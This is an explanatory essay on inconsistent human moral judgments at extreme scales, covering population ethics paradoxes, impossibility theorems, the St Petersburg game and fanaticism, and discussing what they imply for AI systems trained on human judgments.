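# Inconsistent human judgments at extreme scales and what an AI should learn from them

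## What it means to extend human judgments to extreme scales

People make most of their moral judgments about cases of ordinary size, such as a theft, a broken promise or a doctor with one bed and two patients. Philosophers also ask for judgments about enormous cases, in which trillions of people each suffer slightly or the whole future depends on a tiny probability. People's judgments about ordinary cases are fairly consistent, but their judgments about enormous ones often contradict each other or general claims that the same people accept. This matters for AI because developers train models on human judgments and then rely on those models in situations the judgments never covered.

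A standard example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a minute of very mild hangnail pain for each of a great many people. In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) asks whether some number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. Many people feel strongly that no number would. That is a case judgment, an intuitive verdict on one described situation. A principle is a general claim meant to hold in every case. This case judgment conflicts with the familiar principle of aggregation, which holds that small harms to many people add up and can outweigh a large harm to a few. Suppose a minute of torture is a million times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain. Two years contain about 1.05 million minutes, so on simple addition the hangnails become worse than the torture at roughly a trillion people, more than a hundred times the number now alive. Anyone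 who accepts both the addition and the verdict has to give something up, and a repair rule determines what.

### Why an AI might face choices of this size

An AI's routine work includes choices with the same structure as the hangnail bargain. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, notes that people with very different intentions send Claude the same message. Claude's decisions are therefore "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 users behind each request. Claude may help with some tasks even if most of those users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the others is high. It should decline other tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to cause harm. Such a refusal slightly disadvantages 999,999 people to prevent a grave harm that one person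 might cause.

Some systems are designed to make trade-offs over lives. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks that self-driving cars have received too much attention as an example. He points instead to software that helps allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, or that weighs risk to the public against the harm of imprisonment. These decisions involve modest numbers of people, but Eckersley argues that they already raise the same tensions as decisions at larger scales.

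The largest choices concern the long-run future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, an essay on how good that future could be, describes how theories of population value disagree about what to aim for. The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and its ideal might be a vast number of beings with comparatively low welfare. A critical-level view counts a life as adding value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and could favour fewer beings with higher welfare. A society that picked the wrong theory could lose almost all the value available. Measuring such losses also depends on judgments about extreme gambles, on which few people have tested their intuitions. *No easy eutopia* counts a near-ideal future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-ideal future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other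 future.

### Agreement in the middle, divergence at the ends

The best-known account of why judgments diverge at extremes began as a point about statistics. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, notes that the tallest people are not the best basketball players and the fastest servers are not the best tennis players, although height and serving speed both help. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every ten people four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, there are around 500 people three above. The most conscientious of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Adding the two traits gives a total of about 5.5 for the best of the smaller group and 6 for the best of the larger. The richest person is therefore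 probably not the most intelligent, even though more intelligence always means more wealth in the model.

Scott Alexander's 2018 Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* extended this from measurements to concepts. A word like "happiness" covers several properties that usually go together, including how highly people rate their lives and how often they feel positive emotions. A child learns the word from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family, who is happy, and a prisoner in chronic pain, who is not. The millionaire is happy and the prisoner unhappy by every component of happiness, so the child can't tell from these examples which component the word stands for. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts and still agree almost all their lives. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they will disagree about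 whether it is happier than Finland, where people rate their lives highly but report less positive emotion. In Alexander's illustration, one scores Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while the other scores Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5.

Current surveys still show the pattern, though the two countries he compared are now closer. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Finland ranks first on life ratings and Costa Rica has climbed to fourth, the highest rank a Latin American country has ever held. On positive emotions, six of the top ten countries are Latin American and only one is Western European. The two measures also have partly different causes. National income predicts how people rate their lives but not how much positive emotion they report.

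Alexander then applies the argument to morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of rules all learned from the same everyday cases, and they agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. But their ideal universes differ when each view is taken to its limit. The utilitarian's would be filled with rats on heroin, while the believer's would have people singing praise for eternity inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander doubts that his scatter plot captures this disagreement, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the utilitarian's best universe is an abomination to the believer. He replaces it with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Passengers can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs,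 on opposite sides of the map.

The map is an analogy, and it gives no way to tell where the shared track ends. Alexander also restricts the argument to people who, like him, think morality has to do with our own conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of that conception can try to follow those facts instead. The restriction matters less for a model that learns from human judgments, because those judgments are what it has to go on. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that language models can agree with people while judging by different criteria. It reports that the strongest models often match the human majority's moral verdict but give systematically different grounds for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because stated grounds may not be what produces a verdict, in models or in people.

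### Too many rules, or none

Alexander's essay describes two problems that need different treatment. The first is underdetermination, where many consistent rules fit the cases. His two learners each have a consistent idea of happiness, and the everyday examples fit both. The second is inconsistency, where no rule fits all the judgments. Alexander finds this in his own moral intuitions, which favor following the Red Line and the Green Line together, so every destination past West Oakland seems repugnant to him.

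We can treat each judgment as a comparison, "x is better than y", and define a ranking as a single order of the options from best to worst. The judgments are underdetermined if more than one ranking agrees with all of them. They are inconsistent if no ranking does, which happens exactly when they contain a cycle, such as A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Asking more questions helps with underdetermination because each new answer can rule out some rankings, but a cycle remains until someone withdraws one of the judgments in it.

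*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on deliberately underdetermined evidence. The models saw a user's past choices, in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. A concern about harm and a liking for formal language would explain those choices equally well. The researchers then separated the value from the feature and asked what the user would choose next. On average the models followed the moral value only 30 percent of the time, and instructing them to follow it raised the rate but left it below half. The models saw the choices in a prompt rather than in training, so the result does not show what training itself would instil. It does show that models may fill a gap in the evidence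 in a way that people would not want. The test did not cover inconsistent choices, since every trial had a consistent rule to find.

The philosopher Larry Temkin made famous a version of the torture case that varies how long pain lasts instead of how many people feel it. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer, 2017) sets out the steps. The first episode is two years of torture. The second is very slightly milder but lasts much longer, and it seems worse than the first. Each later episode changes in the same way and seems worse than the one before it. After a finite number of steps, the pain is only that of a hangnail, but it lasts for an immense number of years. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over along a chain of comparisons, then the hangnail pain is worse than the torture. Yet many people judge that no length of hangnail pain could be worse than two years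 of torture. Each of these claims looks plausible alone, but they cannot all be true.

### Predicting answers and finding a ranking

An extrapolation target is what a model's judgments are supposed to match in cases unlike any it was trained on. A developer may want the model to predict how people would answer, or to find a single ranking to act on. The first target exists wherever people would give answers, even conflicting ones, but there may be no single ranking to find.

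Suppose a third of the people in a survey rank three policies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that forecasts 67 percent for each question is right, but its forecasts don't settle which policy an agent should carry out, because whichever one the agent picks, there is another policy that two thirds of the people prefer. Each person in this survey is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined. In the torture case, a single person's judgments can form a cycle.

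Research on models' moral judgments has mostly measured how well models predict human judgments. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave dilemmas of this kind to 75 model configurations and computed how strongly each of nine factors, including age, species and the number of lives, affected their choices. He measured the distance between each model's nine values and the human values, and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 21 percent. This comparison doesn't require correct answers, and its dilemmas involve only a handful of people at a time, so it doesn't show how the same models would choose when a trillion people are affected.

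Models predict human judgments less accurately when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum to compare the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The two shares were close when people were nearly unanimous, but when people split almost evenly, even a panel of several models missed the human share by about 30 percentage points. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) likewise reports that in kidney-allocation dilemmas, models tend to give one firm recommendation where human disagreement is lasting. These answers are wrong as predictions of human opinion, but a hospital with one kidney still has to choose a recipient, and it could not make that choice from a perfect forecast of the disagreement alone.

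A common training method turns people's answers into a ranking without checking whether a consistent ranking exists. Developers fit a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each option a score, and they use the scores to train another model. Numerical scores always put options in a consistent order, so a reward model fitted to cyclic judgments must contradict at least one of them. Eckersley uses this point to argue that learning from people does not avoid the philosophers' paradoxes, because the conflict is already present in the raters' own pairwise choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even one person's preferences may be incomplete, because some options seem to that person impossible to compare. A reward model hides these gaps by ranking those options anyway.

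### The value generalization problem

Predicting human judgments at extreme scales has its own difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. He represents a person's values as a function V, which assigns a number to each outcome the person cares about, based on how they would judge it if they encountered it. People can communicate only part of V, which he calls S. An AI's estimate of V, called V′, can match V everywhere on S and still be wrong about outcomes outside S.

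De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the problem of value generalization from the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, for which he reserves the word "underdetermination". If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An AI could resolve every such ambiguity and still be unable to predict what Ben would think of a technology nobody has invented. Value generalization is also underdetermined in the broader sense, since many functions agree on S and differ beyond it. The problem grows with the AI's power. A music service needs to predict only which songs a listener will like, and it has data on millions of other listeners. A system that could cause unprecedented catastrophes needs to predict how people value outcomes for which no data exist.

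His remedy is to infer unknown values from known ones. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health. The same reasoning applies to many catastrophes. It helps less in comparing torture with hangnails, because both pains are bad in themselves and the open question is how to weigh them against each other. The definition also assumes that V exists. A function that gives each outcome one number cannot produce a cycle, so no V can represent all of a person's comparisons if they form a cycle. For that person, an AI cannot just fill in the missing values but must also discard some of the judgments already on record.

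### Four positions on what to give up

Researchers disagree about which judgments to keep when general principles conflict with judgments about particular cases. Some think the principles should take priority, at least where the numbers are "beyond intuition", as the philosopher John Broome says of tens of billions of people. Others think firm judgments about cases should limit the principles. Pummer, for example, defends the judgment that no number of very mild pains is worse than one person's torture against doubts like Broome's. A third group would leave the choice to moral theory, or to what people would conclude after much longer reflection. A fourth view is that no single answer exists and an AI should not depend on one, so Eckersley proposes objectives that leave some comparisons explicitly uncertain.

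## Why judgments about vast populations cannot all be kept

The four positions respond to contradictions that philosophers have proved, and the best-known proofs compare populations of different sizes. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives barely worth living. In one of Parfit's examples of such a life, nothing bad ever happens and the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit called this implication the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers also find it repugnant. Arrhenius (2021) notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Henry Sidgwick saw the same implication in 1874.

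Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because it also follows from principles that most opponents of the total view accept.

### Three worlds

Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) simplifies Parfit's argument to a comparison of three worlds. A positive number stands for a life worth living, zero for a neutral life, and a negative number for a life that is worse than nothing for the person living it.

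| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same people at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | all 100 million people at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The step from A to A+ relies on what Huemer calls benign addition, the principle that a world gets better if everyone in it gains and new people join them whose lives are worth living. In A+, each of the original million people gains a point, and the 99 million newcomers have lives they would rather have than not. Some philosophers refuse to count the welfare of people who exist in only one of the worlds being compared, but they have no reason to object here, since the original people are better off in A+.

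The step from A+ to Z rests on a principle called non-anti-egalitarianism. If two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution, then that one is better. The original million lose 98 points each, or 98 million in all, while the other 99 million gain 2 points each, or 198 million. Huemer argues that only someone who thinks equality is bad in itself could object. But the step also relies on aggregation, because many gains of 2 points have to outweigh fewer losses of 98. Someone who denies that enough hangnails could outweigh torture might reject the step for that reason.

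By transitivity, Z is then better than A. Yet most people who consider the two worlds judge that A is better than Z. That judgment, the two principles and transitivity cannot all be true. Weakening benign addition to the claim that A+ is at least as good as A would not remove the conflict, because Z would still be better than A.

Even if a welfare level of 3 does not seem repugnant, repeating the same two steps from Z leads to much lower levels. The first step raises Z's 100 million people from 3 to 3.1 and adds 9.9 billion people at 0.01, which increases total welfare from 300 million to 409 million. The second step gives all 10 billion people 0.05 each, which raises the total to 500 million and makes the distribution equal. By the same principles, this world is better than Z, and so better than A. Another round in the same proportions produces a trillion people at less than 0.001. Further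 rounds can lower welfare to any positive level, however happy people were in the first world.

The steps can also be much smaller. Arrhenius describes a long series of worlds, A, A+, B, B+, C and so on to Z, in which no one loses much at any single step. In Parfit's figures for the move from A+ to B, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while the newcomers rise from 95 to 99, so it is hard to object that small gains are outweighing a large loss. The series resembles Temkin's chain from torture to hangnail pain, which also reaches a conclusion that looks unacceptable through steps that each look acceptable.

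### A theorem that needs no totals

Huemer's argument adds up welfare, so a critic might blame the arithmetic. Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved a series of theorems that reach similar contradictions from weaker assumptions. Eckersley, who argues from them that an AI should not have a single fixed objective, sets out the simplest. It has four conditions:

- Quality: there is at least one population of equally and very happy people that is at least as good as any population, of any size, in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.
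- Dominance addition: adding people with lives worth living while raising the welfare of everyone else does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people and any lower level of welfare, there is some larger group at that lower level such that it would be at least as good for both groups to share any chosen level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

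The proof of the contradiction is short. Let H be the very happy population that the quality condition guarantees, and let 1, 2 and 3 be very low positive levels of welfare, in increasing order. If we raise everyone in H slightly and add a great many people at level 1, the result is at least as good as H, by dominance addition. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that moving everyone to level 2 is at least as good again. Moving everyone from level 2 to level 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. So a population at level 3 is better than H, which the quality condition rules out.

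The proof still uses transitivity, but it does not add up people's welfare, and inequality aversion is a weak condition. Arrhenius points out that a theory could meet it even while requiring a hundred people to rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. Arrhenius also derives it from a weaker condition, non-elitism, under which a slight loss to one of the best-off people is worth accepting if enough of the worst-off each gain at least as much.

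Someone might accept the repugnant conclusion, as Huemer does, so *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces the quality condition with one that is harder to give up. It describes a very repugnant conclusion, in which the better world contains any number of people in terrible suffering and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this too, since enough barely good lives will outweigh any fixed amount of suffering. Someone who gives suffering extra weight, for instance, can accept the original conclusion and reject this one.

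That does not restore consistency. In the 2011 theorem, Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies five conditions, which are egalitarian dominance, non-elitism and three new ones. The first new condition is that raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to any one person. The second is that, for some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones. The third is that, for some group of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones.

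Most of these theorems assume that making happy people happier can sometimes compensate for another person's negative welfare, but the philosopher Simon Knutsson considers such trades immoral. The 2011 theorem poses no problem for anyone who agrees with him, because they never found one of its conditions attractive. But nobody in Huemer's three worlds has negative welfare, so a ban on trading suffering for happiness does not help us decide which of the steps to refuse.

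### What the usual ways out cost

Averaging is the most obvious alternative to the total view. It ranks A far above A+, whose average welfare is 2, and so rejects benign addition. But it also implies that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, even though the addition affects nobody else. Arrhenius (2000) named this the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives an example with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so averaging favours adding the person at −1. Averaging also makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, an objection that Huemer takes from Parfit.

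The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a compromise that behaves like the total view for small populations and like averaging for large ones. It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows by less with each extra person. Arrhenius tests it on a population of one person with welfare 100, where each further person adds 90 percent as much to the multiplier as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The compromise therefore favors adding the person with negative welfare, which is the sadistic conclusion, even in a population this small.

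A critical-level view instead subtracts a fixed amount, say 10, from the welfare of each life. Each person in Z counts for −7, so no number of them can make a world better than A. But the newcomers in A+ count for −9 each, so this view also rejects benign addition. Worse, it treats lives worth living as harms if their welfare is below 10. A million people in torment at −100 count for −110 million, while 16 million people at 3 count for −112 million. The view therefore ranks the second world as worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Huemer and Arrhenius call this the strong sadistic conclusion. Huemer thinks it is far less plausible than the conclusion the view was meant to avoid, but the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept it.

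Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels would give up transitivity instead. That would let them keep all three judgments: A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. But a person whose preferences matched these judgments would pay a little to exchange A for A+, a little more to exchange A+ for Z, and more again to get A back, ending where they began with less money. Rachels and others question whether it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer finds no reason for that doubt apart from the denial of transitivity itself.

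Huemer has a second argument that does not involve anyone's choices. Suppose four unrelated goods form a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Having P and R must then be better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q is better than R and S is better than P, so having Q and S must also be better than having P and R. This contradiction is a strong reason not to accept such circles just to keep one judgment about crowded worlds, though the argument assumes that replacing each unrelated good in a pair with a better one always improves the pair.

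A weaker principle, acyclicity, might replace transitivity. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used proof software to check an earlier form of the argument, Parfit's mere addition paradox. In that version, the newcomers arrive without any change for the people already present, so A+ is only said to be at least as good as A. They found that the judgments contradict one another if betterness is transitive but are consistent without that assumption, and they argue that acyclicity could replace it. Acyclicity forbids only circles in which each outcome is strictly better than the next, so it allows Parfit's circle, where A and A+ could be equally good. It still forbids Huemer's circle, because everyone in A gains in the move to A+, which makes A+ strictly better if benign addition holds.

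Parfit eventually tried to avoid the conclusion that Z is better than A by suggesting that some comparisons are imprecise. He thought that Einstein and Bach, for example, might be only imprecisely equal as geniuses, with no exact fact about who was greater. Imprecise equality does not carry over along a chain of comparisons, so if B is only imprecisely as good as A+, a series of such steps need not make Z better than A. Parfit thought the imprecision came from a conflict between the amount of welfare and the quality of the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship, which he supposed would vanish as lives got worse.

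Arrhenius answers that the best things in life need not vanish. A life could contain sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering, and on balance be barely worth living. A huge population of such lives would lose none of the best things, so the conflict Parfit relied on would not arise. Parfit knew of this case, which he called Roller-Coaster Z, but did not discuss it. If a world of roller-coaster lives can be better than A, however, then by egalitarian dominance an equally large world of potatoes and muzak in which everyone is slightly better off must be even better.

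### Sakamoto's escape

Sakamoto's paper, published online in January 2025, shows that a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion and still satisfy four standard axioms. Under anonymity, it does not matter who has which level of welfare. Under strong Pareto, a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not make the outcome worse. Extended continuity prevents tiny changes in welfare from causing sudden reversals in the ranking, even between populations of different sizes.

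For a population with welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, the value is

f(g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)) + G.

The function g turns each person's welfare into a contribution, where g(0) = 0 and each extra unit of welfare adds no more than the one before. The function f always rises with the sum of these contributions but never exceeds a ceiling. G is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product for n people), and it is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

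A vast population with tiny welfare can bring the first term close to its upper limit, but its G stays tiny, so a happy enough population is always better. The sadistic conclusion doesn't follow either, because adding bad lives lowers the sum and makes G zero, while adding good lives raises the sum and cannot make G negative.

The formula violates benign addition in Huemer's worlds. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and all three worlds have nearly reached it. A then scores about 101, A+ about 2 and Z about 4. A stays above Z because the ranking puts A+ far below A, even though everyone in A would be better off in A+. The four "standard axioms" allow this because they don't include benign addition. Three of them compare only populations of the same size, and the fourth, continuity, limits only how abruptly a ranking can change.

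Sakamoto does not recommend the formula. If one person whose life is exactly neutral is added to a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people, G falls to zero, and once f is near its ceiling, no improvement in the other lives can make up for the loss. A natural fix is to require that large enough gains for everyone else could compensate for adding one neutral life, but Sakamoto proves that this requirement brings the contradiction back. If a ranking is continuous and avoids the sadistic conclusion, adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding any number of them. Adding an enormous number and sharing the welfare equally then produces a huge population with almost no welfare each, which ranks above the happy one. Dropping continuity allows this requirement to be met, but on the ranking Sakamoto then constructs, one slightly negative life outweighs any gain to the happy.

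Both conclusions also have weaker versions. The weak repugnant conclusion is that there is some fixed level of welfare, perhaps just above a critical level, at which a large enough population would be better than any population, however happy. The weak sadistic conclusion is that adding the worse of two groups to an existing population can be better than adding the better one. Sakamoto proves that a ranking must imply at least one of them if it satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and a minimal concern for equality, and if in at least one case adding a person leaves a population exactly as good as before.

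Setting a high critical level makes the weak repugnant conclusion easier to accept, since the crowded world would then be happy. But if the ranking also avoids the weak sadistic conclusion, any number of people just below that level are worse than a single person at it, even if they are all very happy. A ranking can avoid both weak conclusions if it never treats adding a person as neutral. Sakamoto's example of such a ranking places any smaller population above any larger one, whatever their welfare, and Sakamoto calls it "repugnant in the truest sense of the word". The paper describes this escape as superficial because the ranking avoids the two conclusions only as usually defined, and slightly stronger demands of the same kind bring the impossibility back.

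### Which judgment is false

The theorems prove that these judgments cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Huemer is more confident of the principles than of the judgment that A is better than Z, so he concludes that Z is better. Someone with the opposite confidence can just as validly use the same proof to reject benign addition. Arrhenius finds the published arguments for accepting the repugnant conclusion unsatisfactory, but sees no other condition that is clearly easier to abandon. Whether ordinary people hold all of these judgments is a question for surveys, but the proofs show that no ranking can agree with anyone who does.

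## Why judgments about tiny probabilities of huge outcomes cannot all be kept

The contradictions about populations depend on creating people and sharing welfare among them. A similar contradiction arises when one person must choose between a certain good outcome and a far better but unlikely one.

The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one treatment will certainly save 10 patients, while another has a 20 percent chance of saving 60 and otherwise saves nobody. The certain treatment has an expected value of 10 lives and the risky one has 0.2 × 60 = 12. A hospital that faced this choice a thousand times would save 10,000 patients with the certain treatment and about 12,000 with the risky one. This is a good reason to go by expected value, but it weakens as the chance of success shrinks.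 If the risky treatment worked once in a quadrillion attempts, no hospital would ever make enough attempts to expect even one success.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected value, the quarter chance of $4 adds another $1, and each later prize adds $1 too. There is no limit to the number of flips, so the expected value is infinite, and someone who maximizes expected money should give up everything they own to play once. Yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4, and only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000.

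The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Cramér replied in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that twenty million coins are no more use than ten million. Even if extra money always adds some value, Cramér's version of the game is worth only about three coins when value grows with the square root of the amount. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published a similar solution in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy that gave the game its name. But the solution works only if each additional unit of the prize is worth less than the one before. In 1934 Karl Menger revived the puzzle by making the prizes grow fast enough to compensate for this decline. The prizes could also be days of happy life, and it is much less obvious that the millionth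 happy day is worth less than the first.

People offer very little to play the St. Petersburg game. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) tested a version with prizes starting at $1. Twenty students bidding real money made a median offer of $1.75, and 220 people asked to imagine the game made a median offer of $1.50. The game's infinite expected value does not explain these low bids, because the typical offer stayed between $1.50 and $2 whether the game was capped at three flips (expected value $2.50) or fifteen ($8.50). Hayden and Platt conclude that people value the game by its median prize, which ignores how large the rare prizes are. Their subjects were bidding for money for themselves, so the result may not carry over to judgments about lives.

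The game has infinite expected value if there is any chance that the offer is genuine, because an infinite amount multiplied by any positive probability is infinite. So it is not enough to object that no bank could pay the largest prizes, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did when he called anyone who offered the game a liar. A better reason to distrust the game is that infinite sums often behave strangely, so a puzzle built on one may teach us little about ordinary values.

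### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version in which every prize is finite. A dying person holds a ticket that is certain to give one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1 percent lower, and keeps offering swaps on the same terms.

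| Swaps made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 | 5 × 10^692 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 | 2 × 10^49,978 |

Each swap makes the life on offer ten times as long and removes a thousandth of the remaining chance of getting it, so the expected years grow by a factor of 9.99. Even a cautious person could find each swap attractive. The devil makes the offers quickly, and the person accepts 50,000 of them in an hour. The person dies that night, which was almost certain after so many swaps.

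If each ticket is better than the one before and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. But most people would say the first is better, since it guarantees a year of life and the last almost certainly gives none.

The conflict does not depend on these numbers. Take any payoff that is certain, and suppose that some larger payoff can always make up for a slight cut in probability. We can then cut the probability again and again, raising the payoff each time, and reach any probability above zero in a finite number of steps. By transitivity, the resulting long shot is better than the certain payoff. So every theory that ranks such options must have at least one of three properties:

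- It is reckless: however good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a probability is, some finite payoff is so large that this tiny chance of it would be better.
- It is timid: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff, however vast, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- It is non-transitive: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

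### Taking every trade

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to be reckless. For example, they would give up a certain payoff for a one-in-a-trillion chance of one more than a trillion times as good. The total view of populations has this consequence for creating happy lives, because on that view each additional life counts as much as the last. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that any good outcome, however good, is worse than a tiny chance of some vastly larger good. There are serious arguments for fanaticism, but it leads to worse problems than a foolish trade with the devil.

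Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, with prizes in units of value instead of dollars. Any prize Ben wins will be finite, and an unplayed ticket is better than any finite prize. So Ben knows that, whatever he wins, he will wish he could exchange it for Ann's unplayed ticket. Yet her ticket is no better than his, because the games are identical. This violates the very plausible principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

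Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not come from expected value. Under a reckless theory, for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ so large that a half chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a quarter chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble could then offer a half chance of x₁, a quarter chance of x₂, an eighth chance of x₃, and so on without end. This gamble is at least as good as a quarter chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain. It is also at least as good as an eighth chance of x₃ alone, which is better than x₂ for certain. The same reasoning applies to every later payoff, so the gamble is better than every one of its possible results.

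Reckless theories also give infinite payoffs overwhelming importance. Someone who would give up any guaranteed number of happy years for a tiny chance of a long enough finite life should also give them up for the same chance of an endless life. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being almost certain, and right, that no infinite payoff is possible. These descendants could spend their resources on building an extremely good society or on searching for an infinite payoff. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more certain that the search was hopeless, but they would stop only if they became completely certain, which might never happen.

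### Refusing a trade

Someone who valued the devil's tickets by their median payoff, as Hayden and Platt think people value the St Petersburg game, would accept the first 692 swaps. That person would refuse the 693rd, because it lowers the chance of success from 50.04 to 49.99 percent and so makes the median payoff zero. They would still refuse if the swap multiplied the years on offer by a trillion instead of ten.

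Few philosophers defend the median. Timidity more often comes from capping value or ignoring tiny probabilities, and each approach has its own difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas also raise objections to timid theories in general.

Suppose a machine will save 1,000 people if a particular raffle ticket wins, which has a one in ten chance. Suppose also that a timid theory implies that saving more people, however many, would not make up for lowering that chance from 10 percent to 9.9. An engineer redesigns the machine so that, if the ticket wins, it will save 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people the other time. That looks like a clear improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such redesigns in all, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

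If every redesign was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong. Anyone defending the timid theory must deny that at least one redesign was an improvement, and so claim that one extra death in a one-in-a-thousand case matters at least as much as saving ten times as many people in a case 99 times as likely.

Timid theories also make the value of helping people depend on events that nobody can influence. For example, suppose that value has a ceiling, and that vast, happy civilisations in remote galaxies brought the world's total value close to it long ago. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would then add almost nothing.

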